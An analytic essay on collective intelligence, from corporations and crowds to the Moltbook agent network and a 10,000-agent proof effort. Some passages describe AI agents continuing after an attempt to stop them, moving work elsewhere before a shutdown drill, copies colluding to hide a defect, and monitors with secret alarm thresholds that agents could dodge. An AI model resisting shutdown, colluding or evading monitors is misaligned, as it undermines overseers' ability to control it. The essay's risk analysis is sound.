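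### Whether such systems deserve the same concern

One could argue that fragile networks deserve as much concern as superintelligence, because they already exist and the damage they cause is as real. A patient whose operation is cancelled because of a faulty update is harmed whether or not the software is intelligent. This argument has a lot of merit. A long power cut across a continent could kill many people without any intelligence in the grid, and it would be a mistake to neglect that risk just because another sounds more impressive.

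But how much concern a system deserves also depends on how bad the harm could get and whether people could stop it. In 2010, markets recovered the same afternoon, and nearly all of CrowdStrike's customers were running again within ten days. People could then fix what had gone wrong, and the fixes should keep working until someone makes a different mistake. US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares and banned the placeholder offers, and CrowdStrike began sending this kind of update out in stages.

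This changes when a system adapts to the attempt to stop it. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of success. If the system stays the same, the chance that five attempts in a row all fail is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 3\%$$

Now suppose that the system learns from every failed attempt, so that the next one is only half as likely to work. The chance that all five fail becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{15}{16} \times \frac{31}{32} \approx 30\%$$

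and it never drops below about 29%, however many more attempts people make. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the important part. With the first kind of system, persistence nearly always works. With the second, most of the chance of success lies in the first few attempts, and a clumsy early try can make things worse by showing the system what to expect.

Adapting doesn't require superintelligence. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without thinking. A market can also adapt without anyone directing it when its members learn. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Traders could see the pause coming and probably rushed to sell before it could trap them, so the rule may have sped up the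 fall it was meant to stop.

In a botnet, the operators do the learning, and a clever operator can rebuild after every police raid. But the police can arrest the operators, and the infected cameras can't plan without them. In a network of AI agents, the learning could happen inside the network, spread over many copies, and then removing the people who started it might not be enough to stop it. Some of OpenAI's agents kept going in 2026 after an attempt to stop them.

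Adaptation would also make shutdown drills less informative. If engineers successfully pause a simple trading program once, the same pause will almost certainly work again. But an AI agent that remembers the first pause, or has read about it, may have moved its work elsewhere before the second.

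## Corporations and the claim that superintelligence already exists

Companies also adapt when people try to stop them. If a government tightens its rules, a large company can challenge them in court or move its headquarters abroad. Unlike a botnet, a company includes the people who plan these responses. Companies can do many kinds of work, and they pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare. Some people therefore say we have lived with superintelligences for centuries.

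Whether superintelligence already exists depends heavily on the definition. If a system counts as superintelligent whenever it does something that no individual can do, Bitcoin qualifies, because no person can compute hashes as fast as its miners' machines. But every aircraft manufacturer also qualifies, as do two people carrying a sofa that neither could carry alone. Anyone who calls a network superintelligent just because it is powerful has to say the same about most large firms.

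### The case for companies

Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations are artificial agents and that we already share the world with them. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos but most of it in its employees' heads, and it uses this knowledge to make plans.

Kuipers's best example is Apple, which forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Apple could not have done this if it and Jobs had been the same agent. Even if the episode was office politics among a few managers, Kuipers argues, office politics is how a company makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. This account fits the conditions for group agency.

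A company's goals can also differ from those of the people who run it. Kuipers cites a 2010 ruling by a Delaware court that the directors of the website Craigslist had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of its value. He adds that companies don't die of old age, so they can earn compound interest for much longer than a person can. At 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $7 in 40 years and $131 in a century. Competition also removes companies that fail to protect their wealth, so the survivors tend to behave as if they wanted to survive.

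In the darkest future Kuipers describes, people end up like chickens or dairy cows, in no danger of extinction but controlled by another kind of creature. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because the law gives directors some room to consider employees, customers and the environment. He also thinks that companies lack a conscience and an imagination of their own, and that Apple depended on Steve Jobs to picture products that did not exist yet. He makes a good case that companies are agents but doesn't show that they are superintelligent.

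Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". He made the claim in a November 2025 talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese system that gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process so that they could improve their own part of it.

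Weyl thinks an intelligent system needs a bit more than raw ability, and should also monitor how it is working and respond to what it learns. A factory using Kaizen does this, but two people moving a sofa barely do. He also warns that AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because the AI then loses the feedback that would keep it stable. That warning seems sensible, but it doesn't depend on his use of the word "superintelligence", and calling a religion a superintelligence doesn't answer any of the questions about the safety of advanced AI.

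### What a company can and can't do better than a person

Arbital's article on corporations replies by considering their abilities one at a time. Companies are far better than individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

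A company also has no speed advantage over its members on a single task. It can answer a million letters in a day, but it takes at least as long as one person to answer any one letter, and usually longer because somebody has to approve the reply. According to AISafety.info, no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. Adding people also doesn't make up for a lack of talent. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

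Strategy seems to be more like Go than like aircraft design. According to Arbital, companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their own chief executive. Outsiders can see some of the mistakes, and a company's share price often falls right after it does something stupid. Prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome, are a decent way to combine many people's forecasts, but nobody has found a similar method for combining their strategies.

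Very few companies run internal prediction markets, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Arbital takes this as a sign that companies have little interest in improving how they think. Companies also can't redesign their employees' brains, and many attempts to make an organisation smarter just produce more bureaucracy. This is a little harsh, since Kaizen did make factories better at improving themselves. But Kaizen improved how workers used their abilities, and the gains from that are limited.

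Employees can also refuse to cooperate. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their employees would presumably have refused to go along with a plan to kill everyone, themselves included. An executive may refuse to commit a crime that would profit the company because they fear prison. Every company also has to deal with rivals, governments, suppliers and the public, which all consist of people who think as fast as its own staff. Some of these are much more powerful than the company.

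### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against the World Team, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. Four young players then had 12 hours to recommend replies, the voters had 18 hours to choose one, and the organisers took 6 hours to check the votes. Each pair of moves therefore took two days, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

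The World played remarkably well. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of online voters in 1996, but Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into a game. The World did better mostly because it was better organised. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers, kept a record of every line of play that anyone had analysed, so people could build on one another's work. Stronger players began to send her their ideas. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes by a tiny margin, as on the 26th (42.61% to 42.14%).

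Computer analysis later proved that the World could still have drawn after the 50th move. On the 54th move, three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but Krush recommended a different one, and the voters followed her and lost.

The game was an imperfect test. Kasparov read the World's public discussion as he played and sometimes consulted two other players, while the World had help from chess programs, and it was only one game. Still, it suggests that a well-organised crowd, however large, can come close to the best individual at a task like chess without clearly surpassing them.

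A simple model shows why the extra people help so little. Suppose everyone suggests one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average μ of 100 and a standard deviation σ of 20. If the group always picks the best plan, its expected quality is

$$\text{best of } n = \mu + \sigma\, m_n$$

where m<sub>n</sub> is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

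| People | Expected quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 |

Going from a thousand people to a million adds about as much as going from one to ten. Even this estimate overstates the gain, because people tend to have similar ideas and don't always recognise the best one. The World had the right answer on its 54th move but voted for something else. In 2016 professional commentators at first took one of AlphaGo's best moves for a mistake, so a company of Go players would probably have rejected it even if someone had suggested it.

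### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for whatever causes this. If groups have something similar, it is more reasonable to talk about how intelligent a company is, and not just how good it is at making phones.

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) describes two studies of people working in groups, with 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest for only 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the corresponding figures were 44% and 20%. In tests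 of individual intelligence, the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation.

The 43% sounds more impressive than it is. If there are k tasks and every pair of them has the same correlation r, the first factor's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first study used five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28, which gives (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%. With no correlation, the formula gives 20%. So the tasks had something in common, but a group's score on one was a fairly weak guide to its score on another.

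The general score was a better guide to how well each group then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, which means it accounted for about 27% of the variation in the checkers results. Across both studies, a group's general score correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19). Groups did better when their members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* also found the factor in groups that communicated only by text, where it accounted for 41% of the variation in task scores, compared with 49% in groups that met face to face.

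Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six sets of data and concluded that they do not support a general factor, to which Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, published a reply. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples of groups. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The average correlation between the factor and later group tasks was 0.26, half the figure for checkers. Three earlier reviews had found an average of 0.28 for the members' own intelligence, so it isn't clear that testing the group works any better than testing the people in it. (In the few newer samples that measured both, the members' intelligence did much worse, at 0.06.)

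Woolley's team then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, report strong support for a general factor, and find that how a group works together predicts that factor better than the members' skill does. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the analysis included only the team's own studies. In their own test of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. The original team's later paper, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), finds three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, in a pool of the same size.

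A weak general factor still seems likely. Rowe and colleagues found that 163 of 171 correlations between group tasks across 12 studies were positive. But the factor only ranks groups against other groups. A team could have the highest score in the world and still play checkers worse than its best member. The experiments also used groups of at most six people, so they provide little evidence about a company with 100,000 employees.

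### Whether companies' record should reassure us

If companies are a bit like superintelligent AI, then the fact that they haven't destroyed us might be good news. The researcher Katja Grace makes a careful version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She takes a common argument that AI threatens humanity's survival and replaces the AI systems with corporations:

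1. Companies will probably pursue goals, because doing so pays.
2. Their goals will probably conflict badly with ours. A company that only wants to maximise its revenue may be useful for a while and then do great harm once it is powerful enough.
3. Companies can do far more than individuals, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually take control of its future.

Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, so Grace thinks the original argument must have left something out. She expects people to answer that companies consist of humans, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. In that case, she says, the argument about AI should mention these conditions and show that AI meets them. She concludes only that catastrophe is far from certain, not that AI is safe.

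Grace is right that the argument needs those conditions, because having goals and outperforming individuals is clearly not enough to make a system a threat to humanity. But most of them are easy to supply. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million workers, or roughly one in 4,000 people alive, and it can't grow much without hiring more of the people it would have to overpower. An AI system could grow by running more copies of itself.

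Companies are also a poor guide to how dangerous organisations can be, because the most powerful organisations are states. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of people through genocide, purges and famines that their own policies caused, and several of them still have enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of the world's large cities. Companies may seem less dangerous mainly because governments don't let them have armies. The East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 soldiers at its height, and used it to rule much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

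The history of states doesn't settle the matter either. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and even the worst ones have ended. But they ended partly because rulers die, soldiers change sides and other countries fight back. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. A system without people in it might have no one to question such a report.

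One could reply that AI systems will have rivals too. As AI improves, so will the defences against it, and AI systems might then profit more from working within the law, as most companies do. This depends a lot on whether they would restrain one another or work together against us. Human price-fixing rings often collapse because each member can gain by cheating the others. Copies of the same AI model might have less reason to cheat, though nobody knows whether they would trust one another.

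People also use the comparison to argue that companies are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Arbital objects that this changes the subject unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. That seems right, but the two worries overlap, since companies are building the most advanced AI. If a company skimps on safety to beat its rivals, that should concern people who hold either worry.

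### A company of fast, copyable AIs

In 2012, Kuipers imagined a company, perhaps in finance, with no humans, not even as shareholders. This was then a thought experiment about automation. If AI systems could do every job in such a company, it would lack many of the limits that make ordinary companies manageable.

| Property | Company of people | Company of fast, copyable AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No faster than its members | Many times faster than people, even when the steps have to happen in order |
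| Growth | Has to find and train new staff | Can copy its best worker, if it has enough chips |
| Improving its own thinking | Can't change its employees' brains | Can retrain or replace the model they all run on |
| Refusal | Each employee decides separately | Copies may all decide the same way |
| Law | Managers fear prison and disgrace | Threats work only on human owners, or if the AI cares about them |
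| Rivals | Think at the same speed | May fall far behind unless they use similar AI |

If a company's employees thought 50 times as fast as people, they could do a year of desk work in about a week. During a regulator's six-month investigation, they could do 25 years of planning. Some things would still take as long as before, such as patients recovering in a drug trial or concrete setting in a new factory.

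Copying would also let an AI company put its best strategist in every department, whereas a human company's best strategist can't attend every meeting. Copying wouldn't necessarily produce a physicist of Einstein's ability, because a million copies of an average physicist would each still be average. But if one AI reached that level, the company could run thousands of copies of it as soon as it had the computing power.

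The change in refusal may be the most worrying. Suppose a plan to hide a deadly defect needs the help of 50 people, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

If 50 copies of one model do the same jobs and always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Real copies would see different information and wouldn't always agree, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. The similarity could also help, because if the developers had trained the model to refuse reliably, the company couldn't turn to a more willing colleague.

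## Moltbook and the forecast of general intelligence from many agents

A company of AIs would still have a founder who chose the staff and gave them a goal. Some researchers think general intelligence could also appear in a market that nobody designed as a whole, where AI agents with different skills do jobs for one another.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an early version of this idea in 2019, under the name Comprehensive AI Services. A service in his sense does a bounded job, such as translating a document or testing a circuit, and then stops. According to Tomašev and colleagues, who build on his work, Drexler considers superintelligent abilities more likely to come from coordinating many such services than from a single agent. Some services could develop new ones, so the collection could keep learning new jobs. A translation service needs no goal beyond delivering the translation,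 so people might get very capable AI without building anything that has long-term goals.

Drexler was probably right that many people would want bounded services. But customers also want to hand over long, open-ended jobs, and AI companies now sell agents that do them.

### A patchwork of specialists

Tomašev and colleagues argued in December 2025 that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Their example is a report on a company's finances. The figures below are invented, but the division of work comes from their paper.

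| Agent | Speciality | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Coordination | Splits up the request and sends each part to a suitable agent |
| B | Searching | Finds the company's filings, and news that a rival has cut its prices |
| C | Reading documents | Extracts sales of $200 million, $230 million and $253 million over three years |
| D | Running code | Calculates growth of 15%, then 10% |
| A | Coordination | Writes that growth is slowing and that the price cut may make it worse |

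None of the four could have written the report alone. To count as AGI, the network would have to combine its agents' skills in a similar way for almost any task. If no agent could do a job, the coordinator would split it further, or agents would buy the missing skill from one another. The network might not even need a central coordinator, as long as agents could find each other.

The main reason to expect this is cost. Suppose the best general model costs 200 cents per task and a small specialist model costs 10 cents. If specialists can handle nine tasks in ten, a business that sends only the rest to the general model pays (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 200) = 29 cents per task on average. That gives people a reason to build specialists and programs that choose between them. Shared communication standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, then make it easier to combine the agents' skills.

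AI agents may also be easier to coordinate than people. If each manager can supervise ten people, a firm with 1,000 workers needs 111 managers in three layers, and a message can get distorted at every layer. A coordinating agent could in principle contact all 1,000 workers directly. Copies of the same model may also have fewer conflicting aims.

How fast such a network grows would depend on how cheaply businesses can replace human work with agents. Its abilities could also jump if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included humans a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired them only for narrow or physical jobs.

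The example is less convincing than it was, because one good agent can now search the web, read filings, run code and write the report. Teams still did much better than single agents on similar work in experiments by Kim and colleagues. The paper also mentions that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours, but the best agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If single models become general before networks do, general intelligence won't have appeared first in the patchwork. The patchwork could still end up more capable than any single model and cheaper to run.

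### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, with checks on everything that goes in or out. They propose four layers of protection because they don't expect any one measure to be enough.

The market's rules are one layer of protection. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and access only to the tools its registered role requires. Before taking on a risky job, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic pauses, like the one that stopped E-mini trading in 2010, would start when activity rose suspiciously fast. Agents would also pay for clutter. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would owe a high fee if 95% of the text was already there.

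Another layer sets standards for the agents themselves, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when an authorised person interrupts them. Stopping one agent achieves little if it has already handed the work to others, so the market would also have to track every delegated task.

Human and automated monitors form the third layer. They would keep some of their alarm thresholds secret, since an agent that knew the alarm went off at 1,000 messages a minute could send 999. The last layer is external regulation, including insurance, limits on how much computing power one group of agents can gather, and legal liability for groups, like the liability companies have now.

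The paper suggests that a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because people can monitor transactions more easily than a model's internal workings. That seems plausible as long as the agents stay in the market. But safety checks take time and money, so owners who skip them could undercut everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay extra for certified agents, but that is far from certain.

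Human approval is also hard to scale. If each action takes one minute to review, a market with a million outside actions a day needs more than 2,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. One minute isn't long enough to understand anything complicated.

### Growth through societies

An intelligence explosion is a growth in intelligence that feeds on itself. People usually picture one machine repeatedly improving its own mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call this picture "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social life: larger groups of primates, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

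They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in teams that keep changing. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its own part. Order would depend on institutions whose roles stay the same whoever fills them, like judge and jury in a court, and on AI systems in government that audit those in companies.

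Their best evidence comes from inside single models. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason through a hard problem, their text often reads like a debate between several points of view, and strengthening this tendency made the answers more accurate. But this evidence also weakens the case for societies of agents, since a model that can hold the debate by itself has less need of one. The history is an imperfect guide too, since our ancestors had to cooperate partly because nobody could enlarge a brain, while developers can build a larger model. Intelligence may well grow through societies of agents, but the evidence doesn't justify saying it "almost certainly" will.

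Evans and colleagues mention one existing site, Moltbook, as an "embryonic" glimpse of this future.

### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It looked like the forum site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of communities, but only AI agents were supposed to write on it. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model work on its owner's computer and use the owner's files and messaging apps.

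An agent joined Moltbook when its owner directed it to. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that the agent then downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and worked through it. It looked at recent posts and might comment on one or write its own. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents did this alongside their regular work elsewhere, for instance as coders or personal assistants.

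More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook in the first three days, and some soon wrote about their own consciousness and founded a religion about crustaceans. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently. After trying such agents himself, he called it "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run them on their own computers, according to *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026).

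The size of the network depends a lot on what one counts. The security company Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the number of human owners in an exposed database. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) gives the figures for October.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents when Wiz looked, about early February | 1.5 million |
| People who owned those agents | About 17,000 |
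| Accounts that wrote at least one post, 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 |
| Registered agents on 1 October | 2.92 million |
| Those verified and linked to a person on 1 October | 214,000 |

Each owner had 88 agents on average. Anyone could register a million agents with a short program, so the reported number of agents is a poor measure of how many were active.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). A Meta executive quoted by The Decoder was interested in Moltbook's registry, "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". This arrangement is close to the identity rule that Tomašev and colleagues want, although by October it covered only 7.3% of the registered agents.

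Moltbook was still running in October. Exame analyzed a sample of 24,538 posts and found that the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of the posts from the early weeks and 52% of those from June to September. One account averaged 410 posts a day. Posts that mentioned the crustacean religion fell from 16.7% of the sample to 0.7%, and posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

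Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from before 9 February. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Whenever an agent commented on some post p, they compared the agent's own posts before and after:

$$\Delta = \text{similarity}(\text{next 20 posts},\, p) - \text{similarity}(\text{previous 20 posts},\, p)$$

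If an agent that usually wrote about cooking commented on a post about chess and then began to write about chess, Δ would be positive. On average, Δ was close to zero, and it was much the same for random posts the agent had not commented on. Votes had no visible effect either, as an agent's later posts were no closer to its popular earlier posts than to its unpopular ones.

This method works best on agents that wrote dozens of posts in less than two weeks, and the same study found that the busiest agents changed topics least. Agents that posted less may have been easier to influence.

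Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms. Both results could be true, since an agent might pick up a community's style while writing about the same things as before.

Agents can also come to behave alike without influencing one another, because they all download the same checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied six changes to Moltbook's instructions. New limits on posting changed behaviour at once, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist.

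The checklist also let Moltbook's owners change what thousands of agents did within the hour by editing one file. Reddit's owners don't have this kind of control. It resembles the control an operator has over a botnet, except that Moltbook's members had joined openly.

### Shared knowledge and division of labour

Moltbook kept a public record of old posts, but the agents made little use of it. Li, Li and Zhou wrote 45 posts asking other agents to name influential members or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, five of those got names or links, and only one got any that were valid.

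Agents on Moltbook also had little sustained conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments posted over 40 days, and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30% to 40% of the discussions they start. In 85.6% of the Moltbook conversations, no reply got a reply. The first comment typically came within a minute, but 64.6% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered.

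No study seems to have measured division of labour directly. The closest evidence is that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, such as a community about tax for an agent that described itself as a tax expert, and that 92.5% of the communities covered every topic in roughly equal amounts. These figures don't show whether the agents specialised in their real jobs, which they did outside Moltbook.

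### Whether they solved anything together

*Superminds Test* used its own agents to post three kinds of problem on Moltbook. The hardest came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limit of expert knowledge. The next hardest were school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while other agents supplied the number of games a year and the points per game. In the easiest task, each agent only had to read the last number in a thread and write the next one.

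| Problem | Posts | Posts that got a reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard questions | 2,158 | 35 | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 replies continued the count |

The researchers concluded that Moltbook had no collective intelligence. Single models answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the hard questions correctly, and the whole network only 0.14%. But the network's score was low mostly because 98.4% of the questions got no reply, whereas 81% of ordinary posts in the data that Li, Li and Zhou collected had at least one comment. The agents may have ignored the questions because they looked like exam papers, or the researchers may have posted them after the early excitement was over.

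Comparing only the 35 questions that got replies is fairer, though the sample is very small. The discussions solved three of them, while GPT-5.2 working alone solved five in one run and three in another. The discussions may have been worse than a single model or about as good, but there is no sign that they were better. Of the comments, 76.5% were superficial or irrelevant.

The arithmetic result is more encouraging. Agents hardly ever tried to work together on a simple problem, but when they did, they nearly always combined facts from several comments correctly.

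### How much came from people

Agents on an automatic schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent that posts whenever its owner tells it to should be irregular. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* uses this to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average:

$$\text{irregularity} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

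An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and treated scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% showed human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also looked for the origins of six episodes that had spread widely, including the religion and the claims of consciousness. None began with a clearly autonomous agent.

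Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. This allowed a partial check of whether people were running the irregular accounts. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which is consistent with people running them.

Still, timing is weak evidence about who chose the words. An agent may post irregularly without human prompting because it skips some of its turns or its owner switches the computer off at night. An owner can also write the opinions in advance and have a program post them every four hours. Exame similarly says of its own figures that regular posting suggests automation but doesn't prove that an agent picked its own subject.

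The shutdown also showed that people could easily stop the network. Three-quarters of the accounts that Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown never reappeared in the data.

### What Moltbook lacked

Moltbook was unusually large, as enthusiasts said. Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for AI agents, had about 65,000 agents, according to Li, Li and Zhou, while Moltbook soon had more than two million registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and finds many of the patterns of human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. But a group of agents can show these patterns without achieving anything. Nothing in these studies suggests that Moltbook as a whole was more capable than a good single agent, and people probably contributed a lot to the most startling posts.

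The patchwork hypothesis requires much more than members and messages:

| What a patchwork needs | What Moltbook had |
|---|---|
| A task that matters to the agents or their owners | No shared task |
| A way to find an agent with the right skill | A feed of recent posts, and profiles that rarely matched where agents posted |
| A reason to do work for others | Votes, which 97.3% of comments never got |
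| Someone to split the work and combine the results | Nobody |
| A way to check the results | Replies, most of which had little to do with the post |

Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, suggests that a shared task matters most, and that agents organise themselves much better when something depends on it. That is probably part of the answer, but a shared task isn't enough. Simon also describes Silo-Bench, a test in which each agent holds part of the information and the group must combine it. Over more than 1,600 runs, agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to combine what they knew. Groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks.

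Moltbook can't refute the forecast, because the forecast is about agents that delegate work and get something in return. Rejecting it because of Moltbook would be like concluding from an internet forum that large groups of people can't build an aircraft. One successful network would also be enough to fulfill the forecast, and the agents on Moltbook in early 2026 were weaker than today's.

If well-organised networks of specialists kept losing to single general models that cost the same to run, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis. A network would convincingly support the hypothesis if it beat its best member on many unrelated kinds of task, with that member given as much computing power as the whole network. Moltbook was not set up for such a comparison. A better experiment would give many agents one hard problem and a way to combine their work. OpenAI has tried something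 like this with 10,000 agents.

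## OpenAI's 10,000 agents and the returns to adding more

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed within a limited time, at which point the equations break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving this problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down.

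Those agents had much of what Moltbook lacked, including a shared task, people who passed results between groups, and a reliable way to check the answer. They did something no person had managed, but it is less clear that they succeeded because there were 10,000 of them, since they all ran on a new model much stronger than OpenAI's public ones.

### How the agents worked

OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the researchers then set agents to work on all the prize problems still open, as well as a few easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

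OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and agents could send messages to others in their group. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D require a proof that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups, so some agents looked for a proof of smoothness while others looked for a counterexample.

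The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that these equations can break down too, even when no outside force acts on the fluid. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was their best chance. They moved agents over from the other prize problems, showed them the Euler result, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later they also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas into new instructions. The group of 10,000 that found the proof had received this kind of help.

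In the proof, a whirlpool spirals inward and stretches long and thin, moving faster and faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's public models, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents' proof relies heavily on an existing method by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The method combines infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved by itself, into a flow that breaks down. In the two mathematicians' own results, the outside force on the fluid was too rough for the prize rules, and OpenAI's agents found a way to keep it smooth. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working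 on the same problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

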